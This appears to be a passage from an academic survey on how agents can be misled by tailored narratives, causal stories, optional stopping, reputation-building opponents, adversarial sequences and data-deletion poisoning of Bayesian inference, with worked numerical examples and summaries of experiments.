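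Someone who wants to inform the judge may therefore have to choose data that are hard to reinterpret. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) finds that an honest sender can do harm by revealing everything. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 40% and an honest investigator runs a perfect test for guilt. A negative result has a fit of 60%, low enough for a prosecutor to explain it away, so the judge convicts everyone and is right 40% of the time. Without any test, she would acquit everyone and be right 60% of the time. The investigator does better with a test that misses half of the guilty but never implicates the innocent. A negative result then has a fit of 80%, the prosecutor can't offer a better explanation that still leads to a conviction, and the judge is right 80% of the time.

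The judge could also hold the prosecutor to one story. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers an agent who accepts a story before the news arrives, and only if it predicts each piece of news as often as it really occurs. Her average posterior then equals her prior again, though the story may still mislead her about what each piece of news means. Checking the frequencies isn't enough if the adviser can choose the story after seeing the outcome. The broker's story passes that check because it correctly predicts that 35% of funds have high returns.

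Tailored stories can make people's beliefs diverge even if everyone hears the same ones. In an example of Aina's, voters hear before an election both that the count will be accurate 99% of the time and that officials will rig it against a politician named Bob. In the rigging story, Bob has a 1% chance of being declared the winner if he really won and a 50% chance if he lost. A voter whose prior that Bob will really win is 70% trusts the count if he is declared the winner, and her probability that he really won rises to over 99%. If he is declared the loser, she suspects fraud, and her probability still rises, to 82%. A voter with a prior of 30% suspects fraud if Bob is declared the winner and trusts the count if he isn't, so her probability falls below 1% in both cases.

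Aina sees signs of this in surveys from the 2020 US presidential election. Donald Trump had warned of fraud well before the vote, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own votes were counted accurately rose from 11 percentage points before the election to 52 afterwards. But supporters of a losing candidate often lose faith in the count, and some may prefer to believe that their side won, so the surveys can't show how much the stories contributed.

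### An agent who keeps every story in play

The investor and the judge are vulnerable because they discard all but one story. Suppose the investor follows the maxmin rule over all the stories she has heard. Under the true account, the fund has a 43% chance of being good, so in the worst case the share is worth no more than $86, and she refuses to pay $100 for it. As long as the true account is among her stories and she loses nothing by refusing, the broker can't talk her into a bad purchase by adding more stories.

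A buyer can talk an investor into a bad sale by misinterpreting the data for her. Suppose she owns a share in a fund with high returns, and the buyer tells her that all bad funds have high returns and good ones never do. If she judges the share by its worst case, she now treats it as worthless, so she sells it for $10 and loses $76 on average. An agent who picks the best-fitting story also sells, because bad funds are so common that the buyer's story gives high returns a probability of 80%. An agent who follows Bewley's rule keeps the share, because she would sell only if every account she considers favoured selling, and the true account favours keeping it.

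The judge's verdicts also depend on which rule she follows. With the prosecutor's two stories about the test, the probability of guilt after each result is either 50% or zero, depending on the story. A maxmin judge acquits everyone, which is the correct verdict for 70% of defendants. But a prosecutor who knew her rule could present the red and blue codes from the earlier section as two accounts of the test, and she would convict everyone, as she did there. Under Bewley's rule, with acquittal as the status quo, she would acquit everyone in both cases.

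### Causal stories

People often argue about what causes what, rather than about how probable the data are. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who reveals some variables and proposes a causal story that connects them. The receiver sees exactly how the variables she knows about occur together, so the sender can't gain from noise, but he can still gain by choosing which variables she considers.

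In the main example, people with MBA degrees earn more, and a business school wants an employee to believe that the degree is the reason. The degree actually has no effect on pay. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to take an MBA and to earn more. Experience also raises pay but is unrelated to taking the degree.

A naive receiver accepts any causal story that the data do not contradict, so the school only has to point out that MBAs and high pay go together. A sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every causal story consistent with the data, so she objects that people with high pay may be more likely to take MBAs.

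The school answers her by bringing up experience. Across the whole workforce, people with and without MBAs have the same experience on average. But among people who earn the same, those without an MBA tend to have more experience. If high pay led people to take MBAs, people with MBAs would have more experience on average, because experienced people earn more. Since they don't, the only causal explanation involving these three variables that fits the data is that experience and MBAs both raise pay. The sophisticated employee wrongly accepts this explanation.

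Burkovskaya and Starkov show that her behaviour is a form of ambiguity aversion. She values an action at

min over M of { E[payoff | M] + ψ(M)/θ },

where M ranges over the causal stories consistent with the data. The penalty ψ is zero for the sender's story and positive for its rivals, and θ measures her aversion to ambiguity. If θ is small, the penalty rules out the rivals and she acts on the sender's story, as a naive receiver does. If θ is large, the penalty hardly matters and she follows the maxmin rule, so she pays for an MBA only if it raises her pay in every consistent story.

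This caution fully protects her from being persuaded that an effect is the cause. If high pay led people to take MBAs, the sender could not convince her that MBAs raised pay. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that whichever variables the sender reveals or leaves out, at least one explanation consistent with what she sees has the true causal direction. A naive receiver would believe the reversed explanation from the correlation alone.

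Her caution fails when there is a hidden common cause because every story she considers uses only variables she knows about, which makes her set of stories misspecified. If she allowed for causes she had not heard of, she would see that something like ability could produce the same pattern. But Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that an unseen common cause can explain any data, so she would need another rule for deciding when to believe in one.

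Correcting the employee's mistake is much harder than creating it. Suppose her employer, who would have to pay for the degree, tells her about ability. Among equally able people, those with MBAs still earn more because they have better social skills, so she still believes that the degree raises pay. She gives up the belief only when she knows every common cause, since MBAs and pay remain correlated as long as one is missing. The school created the mistake by revealing one variable, but the employer has to reveal two to correct it, and would have to reveal twenty if there were twenty common causes.

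The employer would have had an easier task if he had spoken first. He could have told her about a scholarship lottery, which makes winners more likely to take an MBA but has no connection with pay. By the same reasoning as before, she would have concluded that high pay leads people to take MBAs. That is also false, but the school could not then have used experience to persuade her, because no causal story about those four variables fits the data.

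A naive receiver can lose a correct belief. If she is right about the causal link in dispute but wrong about a second link, the sender can disprove the second. In this model, she then discards her whole story and accepts any consistent replacement, including one that reverses the link she was right about.

### Experiments

In an experiment in *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2023), an investor judges a company's prospects from its past performance, and an adviser who may gain from a wrong forecast proposes an explanation of the same data. Advisers invented self-serving explanations and made them fit the data, and investors' forecasts moved in the direction the advisers wanted. As the theory predicts, explanations that fitted better were more persuasive. Aina reports that advisers had less influence in a version where they could not tailor the explanation to the data the investor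 saw. Some advisers held back from the most profitable lie, which the theory does not allow for. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a further experiment in which some investors learn the adviser's incentives in every round.

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested how people handle conflicting stories when there is no adviser to mislead them. A computer chose one of two stories at random and used it to generate a signal about an unknown state. Participants saw both stories, the signal, and the correct posterior under each story, so they only had to combine two numbers. They did this seven times with different pairs of stories.

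The possible rules give different answers in the judge's forensic test. Suppose the prosecutor's two stories are initially equally likely, the result is positive, and the probability of guilt is 50% under one story and zero under the other. A Bayesian weights these probabilities by how well each story fits the result, 60% and 40%, and gets 30%, which is the prior. Some participants mistakenly weighted the two answers by how likely each story was before the signal, which here gives 25%.

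| Rule | Probability of guilt in the judge's example | Share of participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the better-fitting story | 50% | about 33% |
| Weight the stories by their initial probabilities | 25% | 18% |
| Use only the worse-fitting story | 0% | 12% |
| Weight the stories by Bayes's rule | 30% | 8% |

The most common rule was to choose the story that fitted the data better, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, but it accounted for only a third of the answers. Aina and Schneider attribute most choices of the worse-fitting story to mistakes in working out which one fitted better. When participants saw the same pair of stories with each of the two possible signals, their two answers were both above the prior or both below it half the time. A Bayesian could not answer this way, and tailored stories depend on people doing so. Choosing the better-fitting story remained the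 most common rule when participants did not know how likely each story was at the outset, and even when a third story gave the correct Bayesian answer.

These results support the view that people often settle on one story, but the participants had no adviser to distrust. Someone who suspects a broker's motives might require his story to fit the data much better before believing it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this kind of scepticism still leaves some room for misleading stories, and can also make the agent underreact to useful data.

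Experiments provide mixed evidence on how carefully people check causal stories. Kendall and Charles, in *Causal Narratives*, tested stories such as the claim that banning social media would reduce depression among children. Suppose depression leads children to use social media more, but using social media doesn't cause depression. A ban then reduces use but has no effect on depression. Someone who knows that bans go with less use, and that less use goes with less depression, may still conclude that a ban would help. Even Burkovskaya and Starkov's naive receiver would reject this story, because she would see that depression is just as common where there is a ban. Yet Burkovskaya and Starkov report that such stories changed participants' beliefs.

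Sandro Ambuehl and Heidi Thysen gave participants a large set of data and one or more causal diagrams, each implying a different best action. According to Burkovskaya and Starkov, participants were remarkably good at rejecting diagrams that the data contradicted. Some chose among the remaining diagrams by how well each fitted the data. Participants who did not narrow the diagrams to one tended to choose the action with the best worst case, as a sophisticated receiver does.

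## An opponent who supplies evidence one piece at a time

Unlike the adviser in the previous section, who reinterpreted existing data, an opponent who produces the evidence piece by piece can exploit the agent through its timing. His power depends on how well her prior allows for what he does. An experimenter who only chooses when to stop has little power, because his data come from the process she assumes. A patient opponent can do more by imitating a type of person she considers possible but unlikely. An opponent who works out each of her forecasts and does the opposite produces data that none of her hypotheses describes, and can make her wrong every time.

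### Stopping at a favourable moment

The judge correctly believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor now has a forensic test that comes out positive for 60% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones. He can repeat it as often as he likes, and the results are independent given guilt or innocence. He must report every result, but he decides when to stop.

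A positive result multiplies the judge's odds of guilt by 1.5, and a negative one divides them by 1.5. Her odds start at 3/7, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to convict, which she gets once positive results outnumber negative ones by three. If the prosecutor always ran exactly three tests, the judge would convict only if all three were positive. That would happen for 21.6% of guilty defendants and 6.4% of innocent ones, or 11 in 100 defendants overall.

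He does better by testing until the lead reaches three, however long that takes. Testing a guilty defendant always produces that lead eventually, after 15 tests on average. Testing an innocent one produces it with probability (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. The judge now convicts 51 defendants in 100, although every result she saw was genuine.

Weaker tests would serve the prosecutor even better, but there is a limit. Write L for the likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far. If the defendant is innocent, the average value of L after one more result e is

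L × Σ P(e | innocent) × P(e | guilty) / P(e | innocent) = L × Σ P(e | guilty) = L.

L starts at 1, so under innocence it averages 1 after every test. It still averages 1 if the prosecutor stops as soon as L reaches 7/3 and otherwise gives up at some deadline. Since L is never negative, the cases in which it reaches 7/3 contribute at least 7/3 times their probability to that average. Therefore

7/3 × P(L reaches 7/3 | innocent) ≤ 1,

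and the probability is at most 3/7, whatever the deadline. This is also the share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor flagged when he designed the whole investigation at once.

The 60% test falls short of the limit because a lead of three positives takes the judge past her threshold, to 59%. With a test that is positive for 51% of the guilty and 49% of the innocent, the prosecutor needs a lead of 22 and can convict 41% of innocent defendants, but he has to run an average of 1,100 tests on each guilty defendant.

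The limit applies to the chance that L ever reaches 7/3, so he would still convict at most 3/7 of the innocent even if he ran all the tests in secret and ended his report at the best point. He could exceed the limit only by leaving out some of the results before that point.

### Whether the stopping rule is evidence

The judge can update correctly without knowing the prosecutor's stopping rule. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) discusses the principle that the same data provide the same evidence whichever rule ended the experiment. The principle applies only if the rule gives no information beyond the data. If a prosecutor already knew who was innocent and gave up early on those cases, the judge could learn from an early stop.

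Standard Bayesian measures of evidence satisfy this principle, but classical significance tests do not. In Fletcher's example, a researcher catches 12 fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and wants to know whether the two colours are equally common. If they are, the probability of catching at least nine white-eyed flies is about 7% if she planned to catch 12 flies, and about 3% if she planned to stop at the third red-eyed one. By the usual 5% standard, the same 12 flies count against equal proportions only under the second plan, whereas a Bayesian's likelihood ratios are the same under both.

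Fletcher argues that the principle has the uncomfortable consequence of making the results of two experiments equally good evidence even if one experiment is far more likely to support a false hypothesis. In the judge's two investigations, a lead of three makes her 59% sure of guilt under either plan, but it arises for 6.4% of innocent defendants when the prosecutor runs three tests and for 30% when he keeps testing until he gets it.

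The Bayesian reply is that open-ended testing also raises the chance of a lead of three for guilty defendants, from 21.6% to 100%. Both chances rise by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3.375. This reply is sound if the judge's prior is right. But suppose she believes 30% of defendants are guilty when only 10% are. She then judges 86% of cases correctly with three fixed tests and 73% with open-ended testing, whereas she would get 90% right by acquitting everyone. An agent whose prior may be wrong therefore has reason to care about the stopping rule, even though it doesn't affect her posterior.

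### Foregone conclusions

An experimenter who could be sure in advance of raising the agent's probability for a hypothesis would be reasoning to a foregone conclusion. He can reach a foregone conclusion with classical significance tests, because if he repeats the test after every observation, he will eventually reject a true hypothesis at the 5% level.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1996 that an opponent who chooses when to stop supplying evidence can't be certain of raising a Bayesian's probability to a higher level he has picked, provided her probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity means that if infinitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Her average posterior then equals her prior for every experiment, including one with no fixed end. A judge who starts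 at 30% can't be certain of reaching 50%, because her average posterior would then be at least 50% instead of 30%.

Some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, require additivity only for finite collections of events. An agent can then consider all the whole numbers equally likely, each with probability zero, and still be certain that one of them will occur. Suppose a laboratory reports a whole number n. If the defendant is guilty, the judge gives n a probability of 1/2ⁿ, and if he is innocent, she considers all numbers equally likely. Every number has a positive probability under guilt and zero probability under innocence, so any report will make her certain of guilt, and she knows this before she opens it. A bookmaker could buy from her for 31 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the defendant is guilty, wait for the report, and sell the ticket back to her for 99 cents, so she is certain to lose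 68 cents.

Countable additivity does not protect an agent if the truth has a prior probability of zero. Suppose a company measures a drug's effect on one patient after another, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The agent's prior for the average effect is a bell curve centered on zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. She considers small effects likely, but her prior, like any smooth curve, gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero. If the drug has no effect, the company can keep measuring until the sum of its n measurements exceeds 2√(n + 1), which is certain to happen eventually. The agent will then be 97.7% sure that the drug helps.

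The mistake may do her little harm, because after 10,000 patients her estimate of the effect would be only 0.02. If she had started with a 50% probability that the effect was exactly zero, the company's chance of ever making her 97.7% sure that there was an effect would have been at most 2.3%.

### A judge with a set of priors who sees the tests

Giving the judge a set of priors instead of a single one changes only the likelihood ratio she requires to convict. If the set runs from 10% to 30%, a maxmin judge who updates every prior and can't randomise acts like a Bayesian with a prior of 18%, as in the section on wrong priors, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 4.6. Under Bewley's rule with acquittal as the status quo, she needs 9, because conviction has to be the better verdict even under the prior of 10%. The results below assume that 10% of defendants are in fact guilty and that the prosecutor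 tests until he has the lead he needs.

| Judge | Lead she requires | Innocent defendants convicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquits everyone | – | 0% | 90% |
| Bayesian with a prior of 30% | 3 | 30% | 73% |
| Maxmin, updates each prior | 4 | 20% | 82% |
| Bewley's rule, acquittal as status quo | 6 | 9% | 92% |

### A firm that imitates a committed type

The prosecutor could not change what the tests showed, but many opponents produce the evidence through their own conduct. A patient opponent can behave well, or badly, for long enough to create an impression.

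*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) uses the example of a firm that meets a new customer in every round. The firm chooses how hard to work while the customer chooses between a premium and a basic product. Each cell gives the firm's payoff and then the customer's.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works hard | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm slacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

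A customer buys the premium product if she thinks the firm is at least 50% likely to work hard. In any single round the firm would rather slack, and if customers expect that, both sides get a payoff of 1. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a committed type, which always works hard. An ordinary firm can imitate this type, and later customers can see what it did in earlier rounds.

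Let m be the customers' probability that the firm is committed, and p their probability that it will work hard in the coming round. A committed firm works hard for certain, so by Bayes's rule, hard work changes m to

m / p.

If a customer refuses the premium product, p was below one half, so hard work in that round more than doubles m. Starting from 1%, six such rounds take m above 64%. A seventh would take it above 128%, which is impossible. If the firm always works hard, customers can therefore refuse the premium product in at most six rounds. (The six need not be the first six.) Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general form of this argument:

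number of rounds ≤ ln(prior) / ln(threshold),

which here is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or 6.6.

The argument comes from *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989), which proves that a sufficiently patient player can secure nearly the payoff he would get by publicly committing to his favourite fixed strategy, as long as his opponents give some probability to a type that always plays it. If the firm values each round at 99% of the one before, working hard every round earns it an average of at least 0.99⁶ × 2, or 1.88. At 90%, the guarantee falls to 1.06, barely more than the firm gets when customers expect it to slack.

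The customers gain from this imitation, since each who buys the premium product gets 3 instead of 1. Other imitations hurt the agents who believe them. MIT's *Reputation effects*, another set of slides, covers an incumbent company that faces a fixed number of potential rivals in turn. Fighting a rival costs the incumbent money. If everyone knows that it is ordinary, it has no reason to fight the last rival, so it has none to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. All the rivals therefore enter. But if they think there is a 1% chance that the incumbent is a type that always fights, and each stays out when she thinks a fight is at least 50% likely, then out of 100 rivals, all but about the last seven stay out. The incumbent takes the profits they would have made, without having to fight any of the early ones.

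The opponent can choose which type to imitate. Levine and Fudenberg's bound depends only on the agent's prior for that type, so he can pick the type in her prior whose later gains most exceed his losses in the early rounds. But imitation works only if she can see what he does. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modification when the players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. For example, if customers decided first and could observe the firm's effort only if somebody bought the premium product, a firm they distrusted would have no way to change their minds.

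### Customers who expect too much of a committed firm

In Vong's main case, customers don't see the firm's effort, only a good or bad report after each round. Suppose hard work produces a good report 80% of the time and slacking produces one 40% of the time. If customers knew that the firm was ordinary, its average payoff could not exceed 1.5, because even a hard-working firm gets bad reports, and customers have to punish these to keep it working. If customers instead assign a small probability to the firm being a committed type, a very patient ordinary firm gets nearly 2 by imitating that type. However, a mistake in the customers' model can make the imitation fail.

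Now suppose customers wrongly believe that a committed firm would get good reports 81% of the time. Vong proves that the benefit of reputation then disappears, and a very patient firm again gets at most 1.5. The firm cannot get more than 80% good reports, whatever it does. If customers know how an ordinary firm behaves in equilibrium, the reports will fit that behavior better than they fit the customers' idea of a committed firm, so customers gradually conclude that the firm is ordinary.

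The odds of a committed type could take about 14,000 rounds to fall by a factor of 100, because the relative entropy between 80% and 81% is only 0.0003 a round. Vong's result describes a firm patient enough to care about what happens after that. A less patient firm could still profit from its reputation in the meantime.

The size of the customers' mistake matters less than whether the firm can produce what they expect. Suppose the committed type works hard only 75% of the time, which yields 70% good reports, and customers expect 71%. The firm can match this by working hard 77.5% of the time, and it gets the reputation it would have had if the committed type really behaved that way. But if some reports are inconclusive, at a rate the firm can't affect, and customers expect slightly fewer of them from a committed firm, the firm can't match their expectations and the benefit disappears again.

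### The false friend

An adviser can build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it, whereas the hard-working firm has to keep working hard for its reputation to be worth anything. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies agents who have to decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Such a person becomes credible by behaving reliably, and Sobel describes when they benefit from exploiting that credibility.

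A two-round example shows how the stakes matter. An adviser tells the agent how to bet $10 and later how to bet $100. She wins the stake if she follows true advice, loses it if she follows false advice, and neither wins nor loses if she ignores him. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. She initially thinks there is a 60% chance that he is a friend, and after each round she learns whether his advice was true.

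An enemy has no reason to be honest in the second round. In the first round, he can gain $10 by lying, but then she never trusts him again. If he tells the truth, he loses $10 but can take $100 from her in the second round, for a net gain of $90, so he tells the truth. A friend would also have told the truth, so his honesty has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her probability that he is a friend stays at 60%. She follows him again and loses $100 if he is an enemy.

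If her prior is correct, she wins $10 in the first round and an average of 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 in the second, for a gain of $30 overall. But if only 20% of such advisers are friends, she loses an average of $60 in the second round and $50 overall. A longer record of honesty about small sums wouldn't help her tell a friend from an enemy, because an enemy with a large enough prize ahead would have the same record.

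She can learn more by raising the early stakes. An enemy prefers to wait before lying only if the second stake is more than twice the first. With bets of $40 and $70, he would rather lie at once and gain $40 than tell the truth first and end up with $30. With the correct prior of 60% that he is a friend, she gains an average of $8 by following the advice in the first round. If that advice was true, she knows that he is a friend. The second bet adds an average of $42, so she expects to gain $50 instead of $30 with the same $110 at stake in total.

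An agent who starts out more suspicious forces an enemy to take risks earlier. Suppose she thinks there is only a 40% chance that her adviser is a friend, and the bets are again $10 and $100. If every enemy told the truth at first, her probability would stay at 40% and she would ignore the second piece of advice. An enemy therefore has to lie in the first round one time in three. Honest advice in that round then comes from a friend with probability 0.4/0.8, or 50%, which is just enough to make her willing to trust him in the second. In equilibrium she does so only 20% of the time, which makes an enemy indifferent between lying early and lying late.

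### Caution against a patient opponent

Suppose the firm's customers have a set of priors for the committed type that runs from 0.01% to 1%. Both products are worth less to a customer when the firm slacks, so under the maxmin rule she judges each product by the lowest probability of hard work and buys the premium one only when that probability reaches one half. The same argument as before gives ln 0.0001 / ln 0.5 = 13.3, so the firm faces at most 13 refusals instead of six. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, its guaranteed average falls from 1.88 to 1.75. The customers' caution delays the firm's success, but could prevent it only if the set included a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise.

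The delay also hurts the customers, because each one who refuses the premium product while the firm is working hard gets 2 instead of 3. Rojas and Vergara (2021), in *Ambiguity and long-run cooperation in strategic games*, similarly find that greater ambiguity makes long-run cooperation less likely when the same players repeatedly play games such as the prisoner's dilemma or competition between two companies. They do not study reputations for being a committed type, so the calculation for the firm's customers comes from applying the older Bayesian argument to each prior in turn.

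Caution helps much more against the false friend, because the agent loses nothing by ignoring him. Suppose her set of priors runs from 40% to 70%, while only 20% of advisers are friends. She judges his advice by the lowest prior, so an enemy has to treat her as the suspicious agent with a prior of 40% and lie one time in three in the first round. She gains an average of $4.67 on the first bet and loses only $6.67 on the second, because she seldom follows the second piece of advice. Overall she loses $2, compared with $50 for the Bayesian who believed 60%. A Bayesian with a prior of 40% would do just as well as she does.

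### An opponent who does the opposite

The imitator behaves as some type in the agent's prior would. An opponent who can compute her forecasts can go outside her prior altogether.

Suppose a Bayesian agent watches a coin and at first considers every chance of heads equally likely. By Laplace's rule, after h heads in n tosses, she assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. Before each toss she guesses the side she thinks more likely, or heads if there is a tie. Her opponent secretly controls the coin and makes it land on the other side each time.

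| Round | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Her guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | tails | heads |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | tails | heads |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | tails | heads |

The coin alternates forever, and every guess she makes is wrong, yet she grows surer that it is fair. After 100 rounds, her posterior for the chance of heads is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which falls to half a point after 10,000 rounds. All her hypotheses treat the tosses as independent, so she sees equal numbers of heads and tails and never notices the pattern.

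If she bets $1 at even odds whenever her forecast favours one side, she makes 50 bets in 100 rounds. By her own probabilities she expects to win about $2 in total, but she loses $50. The coherence theorems in the first section don't protect her, because this opponent decides how the coin lands after seeing her bet.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal rule. For any rule a computer could follow, a computer could also generate a sequence that defeats it.

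Statisticians found the same problem in weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian is certain she will be well calibrated in the long run. He considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since she may turn out to be wrong. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, confirmed that no prior guarantees good calibration for every sequence of outcomes. Nature can make any forecaster badly calibrated by making it rain exactly when she puts the chance of rain below one half.

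A crude calibration check can miss the failure. In the coin example, most forecasts are close to 50% and half the tosses are heads, so the agent looks well calibrated if she groups all her forecasts together. If she separates the forecasts of at least 50% from the rest, she finds that the coin always landed tails after those forecasts and heads after the lower ones.

She could add alternation to her hypotheses. Under Laplace's rule, the first 20 results together have a probability of one in 3.9 million, so if she had given a fixed alternating pattern a prior of one in a million, she would now be about 80% sure of it. That would work against a machine that simply alternated, but an opponent who knows about the new hypothesis computes her new forecasts and contradicts those instead. If he has to set the coin before she draws her guess, she can choose each guess at random and be right about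 half the time.

### Declining to bet

A set of priors does not help an agent who has to guess every round by a fixed rule, because the opponent can predict that rule too. If she may decline bets, a set of priors can protect her while the coin alternates. Laplace's rule amounts to starting the count with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. A cautious agent could instead allow for every way of dividing those two imaginary tosses between heads and tails. After h heads in n tosses, her probability of heads would then range from h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2). While the coin alternates, this range always includes one half, so she declines every bet at even odds and loses nothing.

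An opponent who knows her set of priors can lure her into losing bets. He makes the coin land heads three times while she watches. Her lowest probability of heads is now 3/5, so she bets on heads, and he makes the coin land tails. Her lowest probability falls to 1/2, and she declines the next bet. He makes that one land heads, which raises the lowest probability to 4/7, so she bets on heads again and loses. From the fourth round on, she loses every second round, for a total of $49 in the first 100 rounds, compared with the Bayesian's $50.

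Her range narrows as tosses accumulate, so a small lead in heads is always enough to make her bet. If it never narrowed and always included one half, she would be safe, but she would also refuse to bet on a coin that landed heads 90% of the time regardless of her bets. Her betting record is a better warning than the tosses. By her own probabilities, each loss had a chance of less than one half, so the chance of 49 in a row was less than one in 500 trillion. An agent who followed Lanzani's rule from the section on the taxpayer would become more cautious as the mismatch between her probabilities and her losses grew, provided she compared her own explanation with some in which the tosses depended on her bets.

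## A developer who deletes measurements from a regulator's data

The prosecutor in the previous section had to report every test result until he stopped, which limited how many innocent defendants he could get convicted. An opponent who can remove results from the record is harder to limit, even if every observation the agent sees is genuine. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes a regulator whose decision is reversed when a developer deletes seven of 919 measurements.

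### Seven missing homes

The data come from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground, in 919 homes across the 85 counties of Minnesota. The regulator has to decide whether to order protective work on a new home in Lake County before anyone has measured its radon. The work costs $2,000. She puts the health cost of not doing it at $700 for each picocurie of radon per litre of basement air, up to $50,000. She chooses whichever option has the lower expected cost.

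The regulator's Bayesian model predicts the logarithm of a home's radon level from its county and the floor where the surveyors measured it. Each county's level depends partly on the uranium in its soil and partly on a deviation of its own. The model also estimates how large these deviations tend to be, so its estimate for a county with few readings also uses data from the other counties, which statisticians call partial pooling. With all 919 homes in the data, the expected health cost of the new home is about $2,188, and she orders the work.

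A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete homes from the regulator's data, but not in Lake County, where a deletion would be easier to notice. He deletes seven homes in five other counties, or 0.76% of the data, because six would not be enough to change the regulator's decision. The expected health cost falls to about $1,976, and the regulator takes no action.

According to the full data, her mistake costs an average of $188 for each such home, less than the $212 by which he moved her estimate. The loss is always smaller than the shift when she chooses between a fixed cost and an estimated one, because the shift has to carry her estimate past the threshold. A small deletion can therefore reverse her decision only when the two options are nearly equal, which is why Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County. They also assumed that the developer knew the regulator's data, prior, likelihood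 and utilities.

### How a reading in one county affects another

The regulator's decision depends on a single number, the average health cost over her posterior. To see how each home affects it, give home i a weight w_i of 1 if it is in the data and 0 if it is not. Her posterior is then proportional to

prior(θ) × P(reading 1 | θ)^w₁ × P(reading 2 | θ)^w₂ × …,

where θ stands for all the unknown quantities in her model. If h(θ) is the expected health cost when θ is true, the average of h changes with w_i at the rate

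Cov( h(θ), ln P(reading i | θ) ),

where the covariance is over her posterior. It is positive if the values of θ that make the reading more probable also tend to imply a higher health cost. Deleting such a home lowers the expected cost by roughly the covariance.

In the simplest case, the regulator estimates an average from 100 readings and has almost no prior information. If the readings average 4 and one of them is 14, that reading's covariance with the estimate is (14 − 4)/100, or 0.1. Deleting the reading lowers the average by 0.101, which is close to the covariance.

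In the radon model, readings from other counties covary with Lake County's health cost because all the counties share some unknown quantities. Naveiro and colleagues split the effect of the seven deletions into two approximate parts. The deletions lower the radon level the model predicts for Lake County, which accounts for $173, and make homes look less variable, which accounts for another $46. Variability matters because the health cost depends on radon itself, not its logarithm, so a small chance of a very high level raises the average considerably.

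The two readings the developer deleted in Carver County were low. Deleting them raised the expected cost there while helping to lower it in Lake County. A regulator who looked only for missing high readings could overlook these deletions.

### Soil samples, loans and text messages

A second study by Naveiro and colleagues uses 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequent flooding is associated with more zinc. The estimated effect is 0.42 on a standardised logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A regulator might rely on this result to restrict building on land that floods, so developers would have a reason to hide the association. Deleting 20 samples lowers the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

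The developer has to delete 13% of the data, far more than in the radon case. But the missing samples would be hard to spot, because they lie all along the river and include both frequently and rarely flooded sites. Naveiro and colleagues also tried deleting the 20 samples that individually seemed to support the flooding effect most. This lowered the estimate only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero.

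In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) had earlier studied an opponent who can duplicate observations as well as delete them. One of their examples is a trial of small business loans in Mexico with 16,560 observations. The original data suggest that the loans slightly reduce profits, by 4.71 on average, but the 95% interval includes zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, the estimate is a gain of 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who saw the altered data would probably expand the programme.

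Carreau and colleagues also attacked a spam filter that had learned from 979 text messages. The filter originally gave a 19% probability that the word "send" was a sign of a legitimate message. Ten changes to the messages raised this above 90%.

An opponent can also make the agent less sure of an estimate without changing the estimate itself. In a simulation, Carreau and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of an estimated effect by changing 25 of the 100 observations. That could keep a regulator who requires clear evidence from acting.

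### How few observations a conclusion depends on

The covariance calculation can also help the regulator. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few observations must be removed to change a study's conclusion. They were mainly concerned with survey refusals, lost records, and policies applied to a slightly different population, but the same number indicates how exposed a conclusion is to deliberate deletion.

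Trying every possible deletion would take too long. Removing every set of four observations from a dataset of 400 means repeating the analysis more than a billion times, which would take 33 years at one second each. Broderick and colleagues instead approximate each observation's effect on the result, rank the observations, and add up the largest effects until their total is large enough to change the conclusion. The analyst can then repeat the analysis once without those observations. If the conclusion does change, she has proof that it depends on them.

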